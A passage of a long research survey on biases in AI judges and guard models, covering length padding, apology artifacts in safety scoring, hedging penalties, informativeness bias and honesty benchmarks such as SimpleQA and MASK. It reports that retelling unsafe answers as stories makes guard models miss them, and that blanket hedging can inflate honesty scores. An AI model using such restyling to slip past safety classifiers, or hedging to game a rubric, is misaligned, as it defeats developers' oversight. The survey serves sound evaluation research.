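A judge that works through both answers before deciding might rely less on how they look. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested this on small Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. They padded the worse answer in RewardBench pairs with a verifiable solution. With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts were 83.48% consistent, compared with 73.86% with it off.

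Part of this gain has nothing to do with length. When the researchers instead inserted an irrelevant note about one assistant volunteering at an animal shelter, reasoning still raised consistency on the harder chat questions from 84% to 89%. With padding, reasoning raised consistency on those questions more, from 59% to 72%, so it probably does help with length in particular. But the judge could check the padded answers by working out the solution, and it can't calculate whether a reply to a request about chemtrails is safe.

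On RewardBench's safety pairs, a written rubric improved accuracy more than reasoning did for the two larger models. The 4-billion-parameter model was right 84.2% of the time with a plain prompt, 87.7% with reasoning, and 95.3% with a rubric and no reasoning. The rubric described what a correct refusal contains and included instructions to penalise both hedging and refusals of harmless requests.

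Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps mitigate bias, but their length results don't fit this conclusion well. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini both reason before answering, yet padding flipped more of their correct verdicts than of Kimi-K2's, which has no separate reasoning stage. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it does show that padding can still sway reasoning models.

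### What better prompts gained

Soumik compared nine prompting strategies, counting a plain prompt as the baseline. Among the others were a request for step-by-step analysis, a rubric with five criteria, a second run with the answers swapped, and a majority vote over three runs. A combined strategy used the analysis, the rubric and the swap together. One measure of success was agreement with human votes on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the chat benchmark of Zheng and colleagues. The effect on the length preference went the other way for most judges:

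| Judge | Agreement with humans: plain, step-by-step, combined | Preference for longer: plain, step-by-step, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0%, 66.2%, 65.5% | +0.40, +0.40, +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5%, 65.5%, 71.0% | +0.24, +0.32, +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0%, 65.2%, 69.5% | −0.12, +0.06, +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0%, 66.0%, 69.5% | +0.44, +0.46, +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0%, 65.4%, 65.7% | −0.04, +0.26, +0.28 |

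The combined strategy brought Claude 11.5 points closer to human votes and Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.5 points closer, and both gains remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. No strategy made a significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. But the combined strategy also raised the preference for longer answers in every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o went from neutral to clearly favouring them.

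There are at least two plausible reasons for this. The rubric covers completeness and depth of reasoning, and a judge can mistake padding for both. Prompts that require analysis may also lead a judge to find a difference where there is none. Claude called ties on 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons with the plain prompt but on only 4% with step-by-step analysis. Calling fewer ties helps when one answer is better, but the correct verdict on a padded pair is a tie.

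Swapping the order of the answers turns any disagreement between the two orders into a tie, which can discard correct verdicts. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. Step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy on the same benchmark from 74.0% to 87.0%.

Step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for markdown from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. A simpler remedy, which Soumik recommends, is to put all answers into the same format before the judge reads them. A script can strip headers and bold type without changing the words. No similar script exists for length, because someone has to decide which sentences are padding.

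### Judges released in 2026

Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, and developers have since replaced most of those judges. The largest newer study seems to show that the length problem no longer exists. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The highest value for any judge was about 0.01.

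However, the list includes three of the models that favoured longer answers in Soumik's pairs. Llama 3.3-70B, which scored +0.44 there, has a correlation of 0.0011 here. The two studies measure different things, because Norman and colleagues didn't rewrite any answers. Their correlation therefore mixes the judge's reaction to length with every other difference between the answers. If the longer answers are sometimes rambling and sometimes more thorough, a real preference for length could disappear in the average. And if longer answers tend to be more complete, a good judge would be expected to show some correlation. These figures are therefore weak evidence that newer judges ignore padding.

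*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) reports a rewriting experiment on current judges. It compares seven ordinary judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with eight typed decision models. A typed decision model gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, which makes it much cheaper to run.

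The design improves on earlier ones in two ways. First, the researchers pad the worse answer in one set of 500 pairs and the better answer in another. If they padded only the worse answer, a judge biased against long answers would look robust, because its bias would favor the correct verdict. Second, they send each original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts change on repetition, and subtract that rate from the rate of change after padding. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts after padding and 9% on repetition, its excess is 3 percentage points. They call a judge biased only if the whole confidence interval for the excess lies above 5 percentage points.

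By this standard, every typed decision model was biased in at least three of the twelve tests, and these models were more biased overall than the ordinary judges from 2026. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. Several of these models are language models that developers retrained to return probabilities, so a cheap replacement for a judge can be more sensitive to style than the kind of model it was made from.

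### Which way a judge leans

Reward models, which assign scores for use in training, also differ in whether they favor long or short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one wrong. Either the correct or the wrong solution was rewritten to be at least two to three times as long. A model based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the long one and 49.5% when it was the short one. The other four did better when the correct solution was short. One of them, based on Llama, scored 81.2% with short correct solutions and 56.2% with long ones. A developer who lengthened only the wrong solutions would have missed the length bias in those four.

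A judge's length bias can depend on the task as much as on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred longer chat answers in Soumik's test, but it gave longer translations lower scores in *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had it look for errors in professional translations that they considered error-free. They lengthened each translation by adding the next passages of the same document, up to five in all. The added text was also correct, but the score fell by between 1.8 and 8.5 points, depending on the language, on a scale where a minor error lowers the score by 4 points.

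The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, since the longer translations contain more material rather than padding, and Gemini scored them one at a time. But the instructions probably explain part of the reversal. A judge told to look for errors has more chances to wrongly flag one in a long text, whereas one told to look for a helpful answer may treat length as a sign of effort. Safety rubrics also tell the judge to look for faults, so a developer can't assume that a judge that favours long answers in chat will do the same in safety scoring.

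## Apologies, padding and tone in safety verdicts

Padding seems to affect safety scores less than chat scores, but an apology can affect safety scores a great deal. The main evidence comes from Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who tested eleven judges from five model families (Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral).

### Two tests for a safety judge

Safety annotation specialists wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five models answered them, which gave 2,303 pairs of answers, and human labellers marked the safer answer in each pair. According to the paper's main text, three people labelled every pair, but according to its appendix, two outside specialists labelled the 1,152 pairs about child sexual abuse and three people labelled each of the rest.

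The researchers then altered the answers with five artifacts:

- **Apology:** a fixed opening that apologises and says the chatbot cannot respond, followed by the original answer.
- **Authority:** an invented source.
- **Halo:** a closing offer to help with something else.
- **Verbosity:** a longer rewording by Command R, which the researchers told to keep the meaning and add no information.
- **Position:** the same answers in the opposite order.

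In the first test, tie detection, the judge compares an answer with an altered copy of that answer. The score works like Soumik's bias score but runs from −100 to +100, and positive values mean the judge prefers the altered copy.

Developers rarely need to compare an answer with a near-copy of itself, so the second test uses pairs from two different models. The judge first compares the original answers, which gives each model a win rate. The researchers then add the artifact to every answer from one model and repeat the comparison. Suppose model A's win rate rises by 14 points when all its answers open with an apology, and model B's rises by 12 points when all of B's do. The win rate shift is the average of the two increases, 13 points. In both tests, the researchers run each pair in both orders to keep position bias from distorting the results for the other artifacts.

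### Apology against verbosity

| Judge | Apology: tie detection | Apology: win rate shift | Verbosity: tie detection | Verbosity: win rate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −9 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +8 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −5 | 0 |
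| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −22 | −2 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −5 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 |

Nine of the eleven judges preferred the apologetic copy in tie detection. GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time (97 in the paper's table, 98 in its text). In the test with two models, the apology moved win rates by 10 points or more for five judges. Random variation can't explain shifts of that size. Even GPT-4 Turbo, the least consistent judge, changed 5.7% of its votes on a rerun, which moved its win rates by only half a point.

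The shifts are smaller than the tie detection scores, probably because two models' answers usually differ in other ways. Even a slight bias can decide the verdict when the answers are nearly identical, but a judge needs a stronger bias to favor an answer that is plainly more dangerous.

Verbosity moved every judge's win rates by less than 2.5 points, and seven judges tended to favor the less wordy copy in tie detection. The researchers think earlier studies found more verbosity bias partly because their longer answers could also differ in quality. The judges' prompt may also explain the difference. The second of its two worked examples pairs an answer with a wordier version and gives "Tie" as the correct verdict. The judges therefore had an example of how to handle padding, but none for an apology followed by compliance. The prompt also told them not to explain their verdicts, which ruled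 out the written analysis that sometimes helps.

Position had the largest effect when the answers came from different models, shifting Claude 3 Haiku's win rates by 29 points towards the second answer. An evaluator can cancel much of this effect by running each comparison in both orders, but there is no equally simple way to cancel a preference for apologies.

### Why an apology might look safe

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's explanation is that models often apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, so apologies and safety occur together in the data and a judge can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes this as a problem of discriminant validity, meaning that a measure should not respond to things it isn't supposed to measure. It interprets the judges as relying on loose proxies for safety, such as whether the model refused.

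This explanation fits the apology results, but it also predicts that judges would favour the other two new artifacts, which the study didn't find. The researchers chose those artifacts for the same reason, since an offer to help with something else often follows a refusal and safe answers about misinformation often cite sources. Yet the offer had little effect on most judges, and Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo leaned against it by 17 and 14 points in tie detection. No judge clearly favoured the invented source, and Command R leaned against it by 48 points. Command R also leaned against the apology, which the explanation doesn't account for.

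Judges may have a good reason to penalise the source, since a fake citation makes a conspiracy theory more convincing and arguably more harmful. The apology artifact also states that the chatbot cannot respond, so a judge might be taking that statement at face value instead of reacting to the politeness of "sorry". The experiment always added the apology and the statement together, so it cannot show which one affected the verdict.

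### Agreement with human labels

Developers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but in this study agreement was a poor guide to robustness. Llama 3 70B had the highest overall agreement, at 71%, but favoured the apologetic copy by 66 points. Command R Plus was the most robust judge on everything except position, but tied for the lowest agreement, at 62%.

Measuring agreement with labels can miss the problem because the artifact doesn't vary independently of safety in most labelled datasets. Suppose 80% of the safe answers in a dataset contain the word "sorry" and none of the unsafe ones do. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, a script that only searched for that word would be right 90% of the time. Its accuracy would fall sharply on a model that apologises and then complies, or on one that refuses without apologising.

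Some of the disagreement between the judges and the human labellers may also come from their different instructions. When two answers were equally safe, the researchers encouraged the labellers to choose the higher-quality one, but the prompt told the judges to call a tie. This could make Command R Plus look worse than it is, since a judge that readily calls ties would do well in tie detection but agree less often with people who were encouraged to choose.

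Agreement also varied by subject. The best judge agreed with the labels on 78% of the pairs about child sexual abuse, but no single judge reached 60% on self-harm. The self-harm figures are rough because there were only 108 pairs, but they suggest that a judge's overall agreement can hide weak performance on a particular kind of harm.

Larger judges generally agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they weren't consistently more robust. The apology moved the smaller judge's win rates more in the Llama, Claude and Mistral families, but in the GPT-4 family it moved GPT-4o mini's slightly less than the larger models'.

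### What juries fix

A jury combines verdicts from several judges, usually by majority vote. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built one jury from the larger model in each family and another from the smaller models. Their third jury included Command R Plus for its robustness, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B because those two models' verdicts agreed well with people's and had opposite position biases.

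The third jury was the most robust and reacted much less to the artifacts than most individual judges did, but it was still sensitive to apology and position. The judges' individual biases may explain both. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B both favoured the apology, so they could outvote Command R Plus. They had opposite position biases, so Command R Plus often had the deciding vote, and it favoured the first answer by 13 points.

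The researchers also chose this jury after seeing how its members scored on the same tests, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends choosing the voting method on trusted examples before applying it to new data.

The three juries scored 70% or 71% on agreement with people, about the same as the best single judge, which scored 71%. Later studies of other tasks had similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people. On the main dataset, the jury was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the jury would have scored about 94%. On a second dataset, the jury did worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against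 84.2%.

Adding more judges barely helped, because the first five supplied about 90% of the independent information in the panel of nine. Weighting the votes barely helped either. Across four datasets, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury's actual accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, even when Kohli let them use the correct answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested the median score instead on seven sets of graded answers, and no median jury was reliably more accurate than its best judge on any of them.

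Using more accurate judges doesn't make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that errors overlapped even more among accurate frontier judges than in its main panel of ten, including among judges from different companies.

Still, a developer without human labels can't know which judge is best, and a jury lowers the risk of relying on a bad one. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, even the jury of small models agreed with people 8 points more often than the weakest single judge.

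### Retelling the same answer

The apology test adds a sentence to an answer and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote entire answers and used four guard models as judges. They took 100 answers, half safe and half unsafe, from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests and model responses. A small Mistral model was told to rewrite each answer as bullet points, as formal news and as a story, while keeping the meaning and the information.

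The researchers had people label the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, to check that the rewriting had not changed which answers were harmful. The new labels matched the original ones for all the bullet-point and story versions and for 99% of the news versions.

With 50 answers in each group, the results are easiest to read as counts:

| Guard model | Unsafe answers missed: original, bullets, news, story | Safe answers flagged: original, bullets, news, story |
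|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6, 7, 12, 18 | 11, 8, 10, 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25, 24, 26, 35 | 5, 5, 4, 2 |
| WildGuard | 1, 1, 1, 6 | 6, 5, 5, 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 6, 6, 8, 9 |

The story version raised the false negative rate, the share of unsafe answers that a judge marks as safe, by 0.24 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.20 for ShieldGemma. For WildGuard, the paper's text gives a rise of 0.12, but its table shows a rise from 0.02 to 0.12. That is five more unsafe answers missed, few enough that chance could explain it. With bullet points, every judge gave one or two more correct verdicts in 100, which is also too small a change to mean much.

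The same three guard models also flagged fewer of the safe answers when those answers were told as stories, so part of the effect is a general lean towards "safe". The HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the 100 original answers but only 39 of the stories, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 54 of the originals and 58 of the stories. If a new checkpoint gave the same content in a more literary style, its measured unsafe rate would therefore fall with the first judge and rise with the second.

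Versions with matching labels may still differ in how harmful they are, because the only labels were "harmful" and "not harmful". A story may obscure the same steps with so much imagery that they are harder to follow, and a judge that scored on a scale could reasonably give it a slightly lower harm score. But these judges had the same two options as the human labellers, so answering "not harmful" for a story the humans labelled "harmful" still counts as an error.

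### Rubrics confined to content

A developer can also use the rubric to instruct the judge to score only what an answer provides. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) notes that StrongREJECT, a method for scoring attempts to get past a model's safety training, instructs its judge to ignore disclaimers and warnings when scoring. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that adding text around an unchanged reply shifted some judges' verdicts but had little effect on others. They also found that a rubric limited to content greatly reduced the largest effect.

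The rubric in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has the judge score each answer from 0 for fully safe to 100 for full compliance with a harmful request, based on whether it gives practical help towards the harmful goal. A refusal that names the harmful topic scores 0, and advice for potential victims counts as safe. But a refusal that offers an alternative serving the harmful goal equally well should score between 50 and 80. The last rule is important because a judge that only looked for refusals would pass such an answer.

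Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) goes further, using a language model to write a separate rubric for each prompt and a second pass to check and repair it. This could help when the dangerous detail depends on the request, but it adds another model whose mistakes can affect the score.

A rubric only helps if the judge follows it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested this with an absurd definition of safety, under which ball sports were unsafe and everything else was safe. Most judges adapted well. Llama Guard and Nemotron did significantly worse, most likely because their training as guard models had made their definition of safety harder to change. If so, a developer who uses a guard model is less able to correct a style bias by rewriting the instructions, and may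 need to retrain or replace the model.

Content-only rubrics also exclude too much if the judge has to ignore every warning, because some warnings, such as one about a painkiller's maximum dose, make an answer safer.

### Newer judges and newer refusals

The judges in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's 2025 study date from 2023 and 2024, and the four guard models in the 2025 restyling test all date from 2024. No one seems to have directly repeated either study on current judges, so the effect sizes may no longer hold.

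The closest recent evidence is mixed. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compared several judges' refusal labels with human ones. GPT-5 matched the human labels best, with an alignment score of about 0.98, while GLM-4 scored about 0.79 and a script that searched for refusal phrases scored about 0.75. Typical failures involved answers that opened with a caution and then gave substantive guidance. This resembles the apology artifact, except that nobody had added the cautions to the answers.

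*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested newer guard models with reworded English instructions. Rewording flipped verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo condition did. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered the false positive rates of two guards and raised that of another, by 3 to 5 points each, without changing their sensitivity. These results are encouraging, but the study reworded instructions to an agent, so it doesn't show how the guards would react to style changes in a model's answers.

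Meanwhile, refusals have changed. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify how models refuse harmful requests, after checking its labels against human ones. Early 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. Other developers' models differ widely, even within a family. Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%.

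If a judge learned from older data that apologies signal safety, it could now underrate newer models that refuse just as often but don't apologise. It could also favour Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-8B because Qwen3-32B apologises more. The size of this effect is unclear because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to every answer and did not separate refusals from harmful answers. An apology might improve a judge's rating of a harmful answer but make no difference when both answers refuse.

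Judges can also miss refusals that take an unfamiliar form. In Li and colleagues' data, 39% of refusals also provided a safer alternative to what the user had asked for. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) used GPT-4.1-nano to identify refusals in tests of AI agents. GPT-5 often proposed a harmless alternative, and the judge failed to count this as a refusal. The researchers switched to GPT-4o for GPT-5's answers and told it to count such deflections, which gave stable refusal counts. They kept the original judge and prompt for the other three models, so any difference between GPT-5's refusal rate and theirs may partly reflect the change of judge and prompt.

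## Confident and hedged wording in honesty scoring

When a safety judge scores the chemtrail tweets, the harmful content is in the text being scored. Honesty is harder to score because the term covers three different properties, each of which depends on something outside the answer.

### Three meanings of honesty

Honesty can mean that an answer is true, that a model is calibrated, or that a model is sincere. A calibrated model's expressed confidence matches how often it is right, so about 75% of the answers it calls 75% certain are correct. A sincere model asserts what it believes.

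Take the small-town bridge again, and suppose it opened in 1931. Suppose also that the model gets dates like this right 60% of the time, however it words them, and that "probably" conveys about that much confidence. Finally, suppose that the model says 1928 whenever someone asks neutrally, but will say 1931 to a user who seems to want that date. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, four possible answers deserve these scores:

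| Answer | Truth | Calibration | Sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931." | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Probably 1931, but I'm not certain." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "It opened in 1928." | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Probably 1928, but I'm not certain." | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first answer is true, but it is too confident given the model's record, and it is a lie given what the model believes.

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs many answers and a way to check them. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked models to give a percentage confidence with each answer, grouped the answers by stated confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. The models were consistently overconfident.

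A judge can tell from the text alone what an answer claims and how sure it sounds. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) used a Llama 4 judge to turn hedging words into probabilities, and tested it on statements whose truth it could not determine. But *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the words models use to signal certainty do not reliably reflect their confidence. A judge that rewards an unsure tone may therefore be rewarding a habit of wording rather than actual uncertainty. A judge needs to have the correct answer or a reference to score truth, and evidence of what the model believes to score sincerity.

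### Penalties for hedging

A judge can score a hedged answer lower even when it is given the correct answer for reference. The main early evidence comes from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which introduced the EMBER benchmark. EMBER covers epistemic markers, the words that signal certainty ("very confidently") or doubt ("I'm not sure").

The researchers took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions and that people had already labelled right or wrong. GPT-4o then made two more versions of each answer, one with a strengthening marker and one with a weakening marker. The markers came from the 20 most common of each kind in models' writing, in proportion to how often models use them. Human annotators checked correctness and fixed awkward wording. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and had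 to decide whether that version was correct.

These are the results for GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong:

| Judge | Right answers accepted (%): plain, strengthened, weakened | Wrong answers rejected (%): plain, strengthened, weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0, 90.1, 47.8 | 46.8, 61.6, 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8, 94.4, 91.8 | 67.9, 73.7, 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6, 77.9, 77.4 | 85.3, 91.1, 89.8 |
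| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5, 86.5, 88.5 | 91.7, 91.4, 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7, 91.2, 73.7 | 82.1, 83.3, 88.6 |

Four of the five judges rejected more answers, both correct and wrong, when the answers contained a hedge. They scored better on wrong answers only because they marked more answers incorrect overall. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more likely to accept hedged answers.

The error rates in the GPT-4o row imply that this judge would mark 81% of the plain answers as correct but only 64% of the hedged ones, although the true figure is 84% for both. If a developer used it to compare checkpoints, one that had learned to hedge but knew as much as before would seem to have lost a fifth of its knowledge.

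Most judges preferred plain answers to those with strengthening markers, and preferred both to hedged answers. The same order appeared in a second test, where the judge had no reference answer and chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both responses were plain and 88.3% when only the right one had a hedge. For Llama 3 8B, the same change lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 46.8%.

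To see whether people react the same way, the researchers gave 100 of the factual questions to nine readers, three for each version. The readers' accuracy was 87.3% with strengthening markers or no markers and 87.0% with weakening markers, a difference of one verdict in 300. A sample this small could miss a bias of a few points, but GPT-4o's accuracy over the full 2,000 answers fell by about 10 points. The readers agreed with one another somewhat less on the hedged answers, so the hedges may have made the task harder without pushing verdicts in either direction.

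### Newer judges

The EMBER judges are now two or more generations old. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a harsher test of newer ones. A Llama model rewrote answers to 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, so that the wrong answer sounded absolutely certain and the right answer sounded uncertain. The judges were given no reference answer. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 92.8%, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

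This looks like a large improvement, but the test may be easier than it sounds. One published example of a "hedged" answer says, without any hedge, that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death. The researchers also didn't test the original, unstyled answers, so the errors could come from ignorance as well as tone. Tone probably does cause some of them, because a warning about confident wording raised the scores of both gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 by 3.6 points.

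The same judges did much worse when the wrong answer cited an invented study. Accuracy was 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma, about the same as guessing. Since these questions also came from TruthfulQA, the judges probably could identify most of the correct answers and were misled by the citations.

Judges have less information to score with when the question has no short correct answer. In *Style over Substance?*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in a more confident and a more cautious style, then asked six models to review both versions. Every model scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7.0. For 21.0% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the cautious one, while the reverse was true for 2.8%.

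As in EMBER, hedges lowered scores more than emphasis raised them. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores given by all three reviewers tested this way, while removing emphatic words had a clear effect on only one.

Some of this may not be bias. In a sample rewrite, the claim that a method preserves a paper's content becomes the weaker claim that it seeks to preserve it. A careful human reviewer might mark the rewrite down too.

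The effect of assertive wording also depends on the judge's instructions. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and measured how far the verdicts moved towards it. The shift was at most 2 percentage points with one judging prompt, but between 8 and 14 points with another whose rubric covered qualities such as fluency and authority.

### Fuller answers that the picture contradicts

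An honest answer can also lose because it contains less detail. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that take images as well as text. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer explains that the name isn't visible, and the other invents a name and describes it as carved into a bench. The judge picks the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, answers that the picture doesn't show a name.

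The researchers call this informativeness bias. They had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. They then split the pairs according to whether human annotators had preferred that answer, and defined

informativeness bias = accuracy where the fuller answer is better − accuracy where the fuller answer is worse.

With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy was 85.3% on the first group and 26.3% on the second, an informativeness bias of 59.0 points. Length bias, calculated the same way but with pairs grouped by which answer was longer, was 32.9 points. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the informativeness bias fell to 44.6 points, so most of it was not a preference for longer text. Controlling for length, as AlpacaEval does, would therefore leave much of the bias in place.

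The benchmark hid the weakness because the fuller answer was the better one in 68% of its pairs. Several judges scored above 65%, but always choosing the fuller answer would have scored 68%. When the researchers balanced the two groups, accuracy dropped to around 55%. On the original set, removing the image lowered GPT-4o's score by only one point.

The rubric partly explains this, because its criteria included depth and detail as well as accuracy. But the human annotators used the same rubric and still preferred the less informative answer in a third of the pairs.

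With its own answer as a reference, GPT-4o got better at rejecting full but false answers, but it also began to reject true details that the reference had left out, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. A better method had the judge correct both candidates against the image, merge them into one text, and use that as the reference. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%, though it was still right only 45.3% of the time when the fuller answer was worse.

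### Rewards for hedging everything

A developer who knows that judges score hedged answers lower might write a rubric that favors hedging, for example by flagging only confident falsehoods. But a model can satisfy such a rubric by hedging everything.

Suppose two checkpoints each answer 100 questions, with 60 right and 40 wrong. The older one hedges 30 of its wrong answers and 10 of its right ones. The newer one hedges all 100. The rubric flags the older checkpoint's 10 unhedged wrong answers and none of the newer one's answers, so measured honesty rises from 90% to 100%.

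The change makes the model's wording less useful to users. The older checkpoint was right in 50 of its 60 confident answers and 10 of its 40 hedged ones, so its wording helped users decide which answers to check. The newer checkpoint sounds the same whether its answer is right or wrong. A judge that reads one answer at a time can't detect this, but a developer can, by comparing the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers or by counting how many right answers contain a hedge.

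Judges may also favour qualifications without being instructed to reward them. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measured how well various attributes of an answer predict judges' preferences, with 50% meaning no relation. Assertiveness predicted preference most strongly, at 64.9%, but qualification did so almost as strongly, at 64.6%. Judges also tended to prefer answers that acknowledged limitations (58.5%). These are only correlations, but they make it unsafe to assume that an untested judge will penalise hedging.

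Yin and colleagues warned their judges to ignore how sure an answer sounds and to assess only the facts. In principle, this avoids both errors, because a hedge should neither raise nor lower the score. However, the score then measures only truth, not calibration.

### Grading against short reference answers

SimpleQA, a benchmark from Wei and colleagues, builds this separation into its design. Each of its 4,326 questions has a single short answer that two people arrived at independently. The judge compares each response with this reference answer. A response is correct if it contains the reference and nothing that contradicts it, incorrect if any part contradicts the reference, and not attempted if it neither contains nor contradicts the reference.

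The prompt includes hedged examples of each grade. Expressing doubt does not change whether an answer is graded correct or incorrect. Offering several candidates doesn't help either, since one wrong name makes the whole answer incorrect.

The third grade shows how much of a model's record is due to caution. Claude 3 Haiku declined 75.3% of the questions and got 19.6% wrong, while GPT-4o mini declined 0.9% and got 90.5% wrong. Haiku would be far ahead on a score based only on false statements, even though it answered just 5.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 8.6% for GPT-4o mini.

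Two obvious ways to combine the grades are an F-score and a penalty for wrong answers. The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions. It gives zero to a model that declines every question, but a model gains by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. The penalty method gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −*p* for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *q* of being right then scores *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) on average, so guessing raises the expected score only if *q* is above *p*/(1 + *p*). With *p* = 9, this threshold is 90%.

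The penalty can also reward blanket caution. The eight models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 each got fewer than half of their attempted questions right. With *p* set to 1 or more, all of them would have scored lower than a model that declined every question.

Human checks of the judge are encouraging, though Wei and colleagues say they made no formal study of it. They read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. In a separate check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the judge marked 56 of those answers wrong, 15 of which turned out to be right. The judge therefore marked only about 1.6% of the right answers wrong, but because nearly all the answers were right, these errors made up more than a quarter of the answers it marked wrong. Neither check compared hedged answers with plain ones, which is where the EMBER judges made errors.

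The method also needs questions with one short answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually test short and long answers separately, so they can't show whether a model that gets a fact right in one form also gets it right in the other.

### Comparing statements with beliefs

A reference answer can't reveal a lie, because a model that gives the wrong date may believe it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, address this by asking for the belief separately. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has three steps:

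1. The model answers a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request for a misleading press statement. It also answers neutral questions about the same fact, three times over, with two indirect questions added for yes/no propositions.
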